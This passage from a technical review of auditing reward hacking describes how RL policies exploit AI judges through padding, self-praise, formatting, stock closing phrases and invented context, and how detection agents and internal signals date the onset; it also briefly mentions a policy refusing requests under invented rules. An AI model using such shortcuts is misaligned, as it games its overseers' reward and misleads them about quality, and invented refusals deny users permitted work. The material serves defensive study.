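It also helps to count the credits that the judge withdraws. In the example with 3,000 criteria, the judge newly gives about 100 false credits and withdraws about 100 others, so the total doesn't change. In the invented run, the number of responses that the judge passed but the independent measure failed rose from 30 at step 0 to 72 at step 400. The number that passed both rose from 120 to 168. The judge therefore passed 90 more responses at step 400, and 42 of that net increase, or 47%, were false passes.

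Subtracting the pass rates attributed 60 of the 90 additional passes to judge error. Of those 60, 18 come from a drop in the number of good responses that the judge wrongly failed, from 30 to 12. This drop makes the score rise faster than quality, but it gives the policy no false credit, so the exploitation rate excludes it.

The rate is also expensive to measure because three frontier models have to grade every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities.

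### When the rubric leaves something out

The exploitation rate can't detect a fault in the rubric, because the panel uses the same rubric as the training judge. To look for one, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained model's responses with the final responses of the medical policy trained against the strong judge. The panel models did this twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

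With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Since the same three models gave both sets of verdicts, a weak judge can't be the explanation. The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
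| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training against a stronger judge reduced the decline in overall quality but did not eliminate it. When GPT-5.4 compared all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

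Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly list what a response should contain. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about what to avoid, such as false statements, carried 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria about what to include that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria about what to avoid that it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Responses that met more of the listed criteria also tended to contain more false claims, though the proportion of their claims that were false hardly changed.

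### Can judges without a rubric be trusted?

Judges without a rubric have biases too, and a preference for short answers could produce the same result. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several recent reward models penalise length so heavily that they prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. However, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including two of the panel's three models, and found almost no length bias in either direction on one set of comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges reversed about 14% of their pairwise verdicts when asked again. Such inconsistency isn't a good explanation either, because random reversals pull a result towards 50% and can't push it to 78%.

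The instructions are a more serious worry. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions are medically sensible, but they also nearly describe how the two models differed. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained several policies with modified rubric rewards and compared them with the untrained model, first using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and then a different set. One policy's win rate rose from 20.7% to 88.6%, and another's from 14.3% to 65.2%. They didn't repeat the comparison for the policy trained on the ordinary rubric reward, which had won only 3.1% of the time under the first instructions. So the figure of 78.4% could be very different with another prompt.

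*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides better evidence that the medical policies actually got worse. It trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics from the same collection and had one judge grade the responses against two lists of HealthBench criteria. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria written for each case, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a list of essentials that physicians had agreed on. This result doesn't depend on anyone's preferences when judging answers without a rubric. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. Ryu and colleagues print a response that signs off with "Stay well!" and then starts answering the question again, several times over.

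The case is weaker outside medicine. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90.3%. Two auditors who each used only one of these judges would have confidently reached opposite conclusions.

When experts are judging, comparisons without a rubric can still be more accurate than rubric scores. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed legal documents that a model had written at three deliberately different levels of quality. The order based on their pairwise preferences had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. No policy had been trained against these rubrics, so the low figure reflects the rubrics' ordinary weaknesses rather than exploitation.

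### Missing criteria or the way they add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the main cause is adding up credit, rather than omissions, because adding lets a policy make up for one vital missing item with several easy ones. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the physicians' essentials, and the trained one scored 26.0. Giving credit only when a response met every criterion in a related group, without rewording any criteria, raised the score to 34.9. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Neither scoring change recovered half of the loss. Cutting response length by 42% left the score at 27.1, so length alone wasn't the problem.

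The two explanations overlap more than the dispute suggests. Ryu and colleagues first tried to fix the omission by adding two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that everything in the response be necessary and correct. The policy's win rate against the untrained model rose only from 3.1% to 4.3%. They then rewarded the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, and combined it with the rubric score so that a high value on one couldn't make up for a low value on the other. That policy won 68.0% of the time and met almost as many of the original criteria. Two extra criteria in a long list probably carry too little weight to discourage padding, especially if a response that has already failed them loses no more credit for further padding. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), subtracting credit for incorrect content also gave lower training rewards but better medical scores.

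An auditor can separate a rubric's faults from the judge's by asking experts for two verdicts on each response. The experts should first decide whether the response is good without seeing the rubric, then apply the rubric, since reading it first would direct their attention to whatever is on it. Suppose the experts' first verdicts in the invented run match the independent measure, with 150 passes at step 0 and 180 at step 400. When they apply the rubric, they pass 150 and 210, while the judge passed 150 and 240. Of the 0.20 that quality doesn't explain, 0.10 then comes from the rubric and 0.10 from the judge's mistakes in applying it.

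## Finding when exploitation starts without a second judge

Once an auditor has found exploitation, the developers need to know when it began so that they can return to an earlier checkpoint or stop the next run sooner. They can't learn this from the training judge's score. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score was highest at the last checkpoint or the one before it, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

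A second judge can show when exploitation starts, and Yang and colleagues used one every 20 steps in the Rubric Dropout experiments. But a second judge adds cost and may have the same blind spots as the training judge. Two other methods use the training logs or the policy's own probabilities instead.

To test such a method, researchers need runs in which they know when exploitation started. They can't know this in ordinary runs, because nobody can observe true quality directly and a judge's many biases overlap. Wang and colleagues therefore created runs with a known bias, using CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL).

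### Runs with a known bias

CHERRL uses two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One scores the response against the rubric, and the other looks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy's reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

where the bonus is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The clean judge makes some mistakes of its own. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.095 in a small check.

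The *reward gap* $G(t)$ is the average of $J_{\text{biased}} - J_{\text{clean}}$ over the responses at step $t$. The clean score cancels out, so the gap is half the share of responses that earned the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means 20% of the responses earned it.

Wang and colleagues also measure the *prevalence* of the shortcut, $M(t)$, which is the percentage of responses with a reward of at least 0.99 in which a text search finds the shortcut. A response with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to qualify, so the shortcut will usually be more common in this group than among all responses.

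After smoothing both measures over five steps, they define the onset as the first step at which both reach a threshold:

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{t : G(t) \ge g \ \text{and}\ M(t) \ge m\}$$

Because any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, the researchers try gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%, which gives 12 candidate onsets. They use the most common candidate as the *reference onset*, and the range of candidates shows how much the onset depends on the thresholds.

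The experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks, with four kinds of bias for each. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings.

| Task | Rewarded shortcut | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Reference onset (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Praising its own answer | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| Medicine | Praising its own answer | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
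| Instructions | A three-part format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| Medicine | Closing with phrases such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| Medicine | A warm, reassuring tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| Instructions | Words related to "empower" | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |

Self-praise had the latest onset on both tasks but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a policy trained without an added bias scored 47.4, and the policy rewarded for self-praise scored 36.1.

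The reference onset is closer to the point where the shortcut becomes a regular way of earning reward than to the shortcut's first appearance. Wang and colleagues checked samples of high-scoring responses without knowing which steps they came from. In the medical run that rewarded a warm tone, every sampled response from before the onset already showed the shortcut at least weakly. Other studies define onset differently. Deng and colleagues, for example, count it only from the step at which at least half of the responses cheat.

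### Why some shortcuts take off early

Wang and colleagues suggest that a policy finds a shortcut sooner if the shortcut tends to appear in good answers. They measure this over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which is the odds that a successful response (clean score above 0.5) contains the shortcut, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10% of successful responses and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54, close to the values for self-praise in the table.

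GRPO may explain the pattern, because a shortcut's advantage depends on both the bonus and the quality of the responses that use it. If those responses score 0.2 lower on quality than the rest of their group, the bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.3 ahead. If they score 0.1 higher, they are 0.6 ahead, and training reinforces them more strongly.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Across the six runs, the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, just short of statistical significance. The result also depends on the 60-step window. Over the first 30 steps, the odds ratio was 1.01 for the three-part format and 0.78 for the "feel free" closings, so the format should have had the earlier onset, but its onset came 210 steps after that of the closings.

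Each onset in the table also comes from a single run, and Deng and colleagues found that onset varies when the same training plan is repeated with different random seeds. The difference between steps 68 and 91 could easily be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between 68 and 478.

The size of the bonus also affects the onset. When Wang and colleagues raised the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, the onset moved from step 133 to step 70 for the "feel free" closings and from step 316 to step 262 for the three-part format. But the prevalence of the three-part format reached 20% at almost the same step regardless of the bonus. With a larger bonus, fewer responses are needed to push the reward gap over a fixed threshold, which may be the only reason the onset came earlier for that format.

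Unlike exposure, an odds ratio also doesn't account for how often the policy uses the shortcut. Wang and colleagues suspect that exploitation did not occur in two of the settings, a warm tone in instruction following and a rigid format in medicine, because the shortcuts were rare.

### Searching the logs

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could find the reference onsets from an ordinary training log. Their *Reward Hacking Detection Agent* is given the training step, prompt, response, rubric and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can read responses, run statistical checks and write Python code.

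The agent compares early and late responses to find a possible shortcut, then counts how often the shortcut appears at training steps in between. When it finds where the count rises, it checks more steps around that point before reporting when the exploitation started. If the evidence doesn't support any suspected shortcut, it's supposed to finish without an alert.

Wang and colleagues compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models. They also tried a fixed monitor, which read three responses and the reasoning behind them at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table adds up each detector's errors over the six runs. In the last error column, an estimate's error is its distance to the nearest end of the reference range, or zero if it falls inside the range.

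| Detector | Steps from the reference onsets | Steps outside the ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 269 | 86 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 420 | 329 | 0 |
| Fixed monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 217 in three runs | 172 in three runs | 3 |

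The best agent's estimates of when exploitation started were off by a total of 120 steps across six runs. The run with the three-part format accounted for 82 of those steps, but the format spread so gradually that the estimate was still inside the reference range. In the other five runs, the agent was off by 4 to 16 steps.

The fixed monitor missed all three medical runs. It had no access to the rewards, and its samples were far apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using an agent. But any monitor that reads responses one at a time will have trouble detecting shortcuts like these. The one in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), for example, rates a response from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" becomes suspicious only when the phrase spreads through the high-scoring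 responses over a few dozen steps.

Comparing only the first and last checkpoints doesn't work either. In one trial, an agent running on another model noticed the "empower" words but dated their onset to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116. Human auditors can avoid this by checking the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the onset, and so on. In the invented run, four such checks would narrow the start of a phrase's rise to a 25-step window, if the phrase keeps spreading once it starts.

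**False alarms.** Wang and colleagues don't report results for the agent on the two settings without exploitation or on policies trained without an added bias. All six logs in the comparison contained exploitation, so the results show how well the agent identifies when exploitation starts, but not how often it would raise a false alarm on a run without exploitation.

To measure this, an auditor could first shuffle the step labels in a log. A shuffled log has no trend over time, so any onset the agent reports is a false alarm. A harder test would use logs from policies trained with a correct answer key. Those policies also change their style as they improve, and a useful habit such as checking the result may spread the same way a useless phrase does.

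The agent has to decide whether it is looking at improvement or exploitation, so it is in effect another AI judge. That decision was easy when the shortcut was adding the word "empower" to responses, but it will be harder when the responses from late in training look better to most language models.

The agent's results also vary between trials. In one trial with the 397-billion-parameter model, the agent dated the "empower" shortcut to step 115, but the paper's comparison lists step 157. The paper calls its reported figures averages of repeated trials in one place and representative runs in another, so the totals in the table may hide a lot of this variation.

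A model can also estimate accurately when exploitation starts but misidentify the exploit. For self-praise in medicine, the same model's estimate was within one step of the actual onset, but it labeled the exploit a format template. A developer who acted on that label would have fixed the wrong flaw.

### The policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric. It doesn't involve searching for a shortcut.

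At each checkpoint, the policy answers 300 prompts ten times each with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then calculates how probable each of those 3,000 responses is, once with the rubric in view and once with only the prompt. Let $\ell_{\text{with}}(o)$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}(o)$ be the average log-probability per token of response $o$ in the two cases. The gap is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{3000}\sum_{o}\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with}}(o)\big]$$

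The gap is normally negative, because a response written to satisfy a rubric is more probable when the rubric is in the prompt. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.90 without the rubric and −0.60 with it. The gap is then −0.30, so a typical token is $e^{-0.30} \approx 0.74$ times as probable without the rubric. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being shown it, the gap rises towards zero.

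This works only if the responses written with the rubric in view stay good. Otherwise, the gap could close because those responses got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel grade these responses at ten checkpoints in both weak-judge runs. The responses' average score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above anything the policy achieved without seeing the rubric.

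In the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak judges, the gap peaked partway through training, then levelled off or fell. With the strong judges, it kept rising to the last checkpoint.

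Larger policies gave similar results in medicine with the weak judge. The two peaks fell on the same step for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter policies and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter one. Stopping at the gap's peak would have lowered the panel score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The signal was accurate, but ignoring it would have made little difference in these runs.

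Longer responses don't explain why the gap closed. Responses in medicine grew by a factor of 4.1 with the weak judge and 2.8 with the strong one, but the gap stopped closing only with the weak judge.

### A plateau isn't proof of exploitation

A peak in the self-internalization gap suggests that the policy has stopped getting better at satisfying the rubric. The policy may be exploiting the judge, or it may have learned all it can from the training prompts. If the judge's score flattens at the same time, there may be no exploitation. There is more reason to suspect exploitation if the score keeps climbing after the gap has peaked.

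Exploitation can also begin long before the peak. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel was already rejecting much of the new credit at the first measurement, but the gap didn't peak until step 250. The same could happen in the invented run. Because its quality rises, the gap might keep closing until step 400, and the developers would have no reason to stop.

The gap can't detect a faulty rubric either, because it is measured against a response written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still closing at the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

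Other warning signs come from the policy's knowledge or from its rewards. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models against tests that they could cheat. At each checkpoint, they showed the policy a set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Policies became better at answering these questions before they cheated often, and accurate answers predicted later cheating even when little cheating was visible.

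The method still needs AI judges to score the policy's answers, and a policy may use what it has learned about the tests to pass them honestly. The method may also work less well with an AI judge, whose preferences are harder to describe than a flaw in a test.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a stopping rule, based on how polarised the rewards are, for training in which each round's policy helps produce the next round's rubrics. At both model sizes tested, the polarisation measure crossed its threshold one round before performance collapsed.

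### Natural errors may have no starting step

It is unusually easy to tell when exploitation starts in CHERRL, because each run has one added bias that a text search can find, and the bonus is worth half the full range of the clean score. A real judge makes many smaller errors at once. The false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs may not leave any repeated phrase for an agent to count.

They were also present from the beginning, so the question of when exploitation started may have no good answer. An auditor can still ask when false credit began to grow faster than true credit, or when quality stopped rising. The self-internalization gap is relevant to the second question, and it has the advantage that Mahmoud and colleagues tested it on natural errors. But their evidence comes from six runs with policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues used only a 4-billion-parameter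 policy.

Both methods take little enough work that developers can use them to choose which checkpoints the experts should grade. If the developers of the invented run saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, they would have 17. At 100 hours of expert time per checkpoint, grading them all would take 1,700 hours. Suppose the agent finds that a new stock phrase first appears at step 150, and the gap peaks at step 225. The experts could then grade only steps 0, 150, 225 and 400, which would take 400 hours.

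## Confirming the cause by editing responses

Suppose the developers of the invented run search their logs and find that, as the judge's pass rate rose, more responses ended with a self-assessment such as "This solution is complete and correct." The criterion about checking results also showed DIF. This doesn't prove that the judge rewards the phrase. A policy that learns to check its work may also learn to say so, and the judge might be rewarding the checks. Rejecting every response that ends this way would then penalise some of the policy's best work.

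Editing the responses can show which of the two explanations is right. If the auditor deletes only the closing sentences and the judge then passes far fewer responses, those sentences were helping responses pass.

### Removing a feature and adding it

The auditor first compares responses to the same prompts from early and late in training and lists what has changed. A search for the onset of exploitation may already have turned up a suspected feature. The auditor should define this feature narrowly enough that two people would mark the same text, for example a final sentence that assures the reader the answer is correct and contains no calculation.

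The auditor then removes the feature from late responses and adds it to early ones that lack it. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the edits compares the versions and discards any pair in which the answer, the facts or the reasoning changed. Finally, the judge and the independent measure score both versions. With $J$ and $I$ as their pass rates, the feature's contribution to the judge's bias is

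$$(J_{\text{with}} - J_{\text{without}}) - (I_{\text{with}} - I_{\text{without}})$$

All the figures in this table are invented:

| Responses | Judge's pass rate | Independent measure's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Step 400, as written | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Step 400, self-assessment removed | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Step 0, as written | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 0, self-assessment added | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Removing the sentence from the late responses gives

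$$(0.80 - 0.62) - (0.60 - 0.59) = 0.17$$

The judge's pass rate had risen by 0.20 more than the independent measure's, and the self-assessment accounts for about 0.17 of that excess. The other 0.03 may come from a different feature or from chance. If removing the self-assessment turned 57 of the judge's passes into failures and three failures into passes, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.18 drop in the judge's pass rate is about 0.13 to 0.23.

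The independent measure shows whether the deleted sentence had any value. If the pass rate on that measure had fallen from 0.60 to 0.45, the sentence would have contributed only 0.03 to the bias, because the judge would mostly have been rewarding something that made the responses better.

The closing self-assessment accounts for the full 0.17 of the rise in the judge's pass rate only if the step-0 responses rarely ended with one. If many did, deleting it from them might lower the judge's pass rate by 0.05 and leave the independent measure's unchanged. The self-assessment would then have inflated the judge's pass rate by 0.05 before training and 0.17 afterwards, so it would account for 0.12 of the rise.

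Adding the sentence to early responses raised the judge's pass rate by 0.12, while removing it from late responses lowered the rate by 0.18. The effects can differ in size because a closing sentence helps only responses that are close to passing, and many early ones may be too weak. If adding it had had no effect, the auditor should have suspected that the sentence works only in combination with something else in the late responses.

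As in trend scoring, some responses that passed will fail when the judge scores them again, even if the text hasn't changed, so the auditor should have the judge rescore the unedited versions in the same session as the edited ones. If a language model makes the edits, it should also rewrite some responses without removing the feature, because rewriting alone may change the score.

### An accidental case

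*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit found during work on a different subject. Su was training four models on four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with the correct answers. The only unusual run trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on HotpotQA alone. Its judged accuracy stayed near 30% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the policy had never trained on, judged accuracy rose from about 5% to about 95%.

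Su checked the verdicts by searching each response for the correct answer or its main words. On a sample of 150 HotpotQA questions at the end of training, the judge passed 50.7% of the responses, but only 16.0% contained the answer. On SimpleQA, the figures were 31.3% and 6.7%. Su doesn't explain why judged accuracy in these samples is so far below 95%. The judge passed wrong answers even though its prompt included the correct one, so giving a judge the answer key isn't equivalent to having a program check responses against it. Random inconsistency wasn't the cause, because when GPT-4o graded the same responses five times, it gave 95% to 97% of them the same grade every time.

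Comparing the runs suggested a possible cause. In the exploiting run, 59% of HotpotQA responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. Su then asked GPT-4o, and later GPT-5, to add headings and bullet points to responses without changing the answers, and had the judge regrade them.

| Responses | As written | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
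|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Exploiting policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Original model, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Exploiting policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Formatting alone raised the original model's judged accuracy by 7 to 15 points. The judge's pass rate was about 26 points higher for the exploiting policy than for the original model on each set of questions, so reformatting reproduced between a quarter and just over half of the difference. These figures don't support Su's conclusion that the exploiting policy's high scores came entirely from its formatting. The invented context may explain much of the rest of the difference, since a reformatter told to preserve the content wouldn't add it.

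Two further checks would have made the test stronger. Su added formatting to responses, but stripping it from the exploiting policy's responses would have tested more directly what that policy was being rewarded for. Su also doesn't report an answer match on the reformatted text. GPT-4o and GPT-5 know many of these facts, so they could have corrected some wrong answers while reformatting, and the judge would then have been right to pass more responses. Searching both versions for the correct answers would easily show whether this happened.

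Su has since replaced the judge's long grading prompt with a five-line one and has not seen the behaviour again in many runs. How reassuring this is depends on the number of runs. Before the change, the policy exploited the judge in one run out of 16. At that rate, ten clean runs would happen about half the time even if the new prompt made no difference.

### What essay scoring learned

Testing companies have used edits like these on automated essay scorers for more than a decade. ETS holds a patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), on a method in which the engine scores a set of responses before and after a transformation.

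In the ETS study *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts on writing and language technology wrote essays that they thought e-rater, ETS's automated essay scorer, would score too high or too low. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) reports that it was easier to get a score that was too high than one that was too low, and that repeating the same paragraphs over and over was enough to get a high one.

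Editing ordinary essays shows how much a trick changes the score, whereas an essay written to fool the scoring engine shows only that a weakness exists. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014), ETS researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Cahill and colleagues report that e-rater's score stayed the same for 80% to 90% of the essays. Perelman points out in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the study changed only 5% of the words. That is 15 words in a 300-word essay. If an edit is smaller than the change that training produced, an unchanged score is weak evidence that the trick doesn't work.

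A trick that fools one scorer may have the opposite effect on another. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, edited 545 short answers from a test of personal and professional skills, which a system built on GPT-5 models scored from 1 to 5. Appending a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. In an earlier study of a different kind of scorer, the same edit had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but had no effect on scores. Adding a memorised sentence about acting in a respectful and non-judgmental manner raised the average only from 3.11 to 3.28.

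Memorised text can also make human and machine scores differ. TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes* quotes ETS as suggesting that this may explain part of the gap between the two for test-takers from mainland China, where coaching schools have students memorise large chunks of text. Human raters may recognise the text as somewhat off topic and mark it down, while e-rater would give it a high score for grammar and structure. To confirm that memorised text causes such a gap, an auditor still needs to remove it and score the essays again, because the groups of essays being compared may differ in other ways.

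Walsh and Ivan's sample size is a useful guide. They estimated from simulations that at least 500 responses would measure each effect to within about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also sampled evenly from low-, middle- and high-scoring responses so that weak answers were well represented. An auditor who samples this way should reweight the results before comparing them with a pass rate from the whole checkpoint.

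**Flags for known tricks.** Once developers have confirmed a quirk, they may want a rule that catches it. Cahill and colleagues built one for Babel, a program by Perelman and others that generates grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Their classifier separated Babel essays from honest ones perfectly. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, it flagged 76, or about one in 5,700. Human raters had given each of the 76 the lowest score or declared it unscorable, so the flag did no visible harm to honest writers. Perelman objects that the classifier solves a problem nobody has, since students can't run Babel in an examination room. A policy doesn't face that limit and can produce any text that earns reward, but it can also switch to text that the rule doesn't cover.

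### Catalogues and automated tests

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular bias can work through a list of known ones. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compiled twelve and tested six models for them. Some tests edit the answer, for instance by lengthening it or inserting an invented citation. Others change the instructions, for instance by telling the judge that 90% of people prefer one answer. The edits must not alter whether an answer is correct, so any change in the verdict counts as bias.

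It is hard to guess which items on such a list will affect a particular judge. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, tested seven kinds of cue on seven judges, using answers to 4,500 questions. On a ten-point scale, a note that the response had been carefully revised raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by 0.41 to 1.15 points, depending on the benchmark. That cue is much like the self-assessment in the invented run. But a note that 92% of reviewers had found the response helpful lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on all nine benchmarks. Across all seven judges, unfavourable cues had much larger effects than favourable ones. The favourable cues hardly changed GPT-4.1's scores on average, though one of them could still have an effect that the average hides.

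The *Evaluator Stress Test* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) is meant to automate the whole procedure. It perturbs what the evaluator scores and checks that the perturbations preserved the meaning. Its results in reinforcement learning look encouraging. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, 78.4% of its alarms were correct (precision) and it caught 81.7% of the exploitation (recall).

However, those two percentages are not evidence that editing works. An earlier version of the same paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), reports exactly the same figures for six statistical detectors that don't edit anything. One detector flags a falling correlation between the training reward and the true objective, another flags implausibly high scores, and a third flags unusual sequences of actions. The episodes came from Atari games,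 simulated robots, grid worlds and a few purpose-built environments, where a program can often calculate the true objective. The correlation detector needs that objective as input, so for a language model it would depend on the independent measure that the auditor already has.

### Where editing fails

Features can interact. Suppose late responses have both a closing self-assessment and headings, and the judge overrates a response that has either one. Removing only the self-assessment then changes nothing, because the headings are enough, and removing only the headings changes nothing either. An auditor who tests one feature at a time would clear both. If the judge instead overrates only responses that have both, removing either one produces the whole drop, and adding up the two effects counts it twice. The judge's pass rates in these two invented cases would be:

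| Version of the late responses | Either feature is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Self-assessment removed | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Headings removed | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Both removed | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Scoring all four versions of 300 responses takes 1,200 verdicts, which is a manageable number for an AI judge. Testing every combination of ten features would take 1,024 versions of each response, so the auditor has to combine only the features they most suspect.

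Interactions also make the judge harder to repair. If developers correct it for one bias, the policy may start exploiting a related one, much as Lyu and colleagues' policy switched to another pattern when they blocked the first. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that scores on the responses used for an audit can't distinguish this outcome from a successful correction, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. The policy writes different responses after the correction, and only those can show whether it worked. The auditor should therefore train the policy against the corrected judge for a while and repeat the whole comparison on the new responses.

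An edit can damage the response. A closing sentence such as "Checking: 5 + 8 + 28 = 41, so the total is correct" contains a real check, so if the auditor deletes all of it, the judge may rightly withdraw credit for checking. The auditor should delete the assurance and keep the sum. Simple insertions and deletions are safer than rewriting because they leave the rest of the response unchanged. Four of Xu and colleagues' seven cues leave the answer itself untouched. The other three involve rewriting, and for two of them Xu and colleagues had people confirm that the quality hadn't changed.

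The independent measure will detect such damage only if it covers the part of the response that was damaged. An answer key would miss a rewrite that removed half of a correct derivation but kept the final number. Experts would notice, but the feature being tested may sway them too. If a confident ending raises the experts' pass rate as much as the judge's, removing it lowers both rates by the same amount, and the formula gives zero, as though the ending had real value. For tasks with checkable answers, the auditor can use both an answer key and experts. For other tasks, it helps to show the experts the edited and unedited versions on different days, or to give the two versions to different experts, and to ask for specific errors as well as an overall verdict.

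**Quirks that nobody thinks to test.** Liu and colleagues caught a policy refusing requests under invented rules, a behavior that no catalogue from 2024 would have included. Comparing the excess that the confirmed features account for with the total at least shows when something is missing. If they account for 0.17 of an excess of 0.20, the search is nearly finished. If they account for 0.05, the judge has another weakness, the independent measure is wrong, or the errors are too varied for any single feature to capture, which may be true of Mahmoud and colleagues' false credits.

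In such cases, the auditor can still take a response that the judge passed and the experts failed, delete one paragraph, and have the judge score it again. Repeating this for each paragraph in turn shows which one the verdict depends on. After about 50 responses, the auditor may find that the decisive paragraphs share a feature that nobody had put on the list.

### Looking inside the judge

When developers can run the judge themselves, they can also change its internal state and leave the text alone. As a language model reads a response, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Xu and colleagues recorded these for pairs of inputs that differed only in a cue, such as a note about what earlier reviewers had thought. For each kind of cue, the differences pointed in a similar direction, $v$. They then shifted the activations $h$ at one layer while the judge was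 scoring:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

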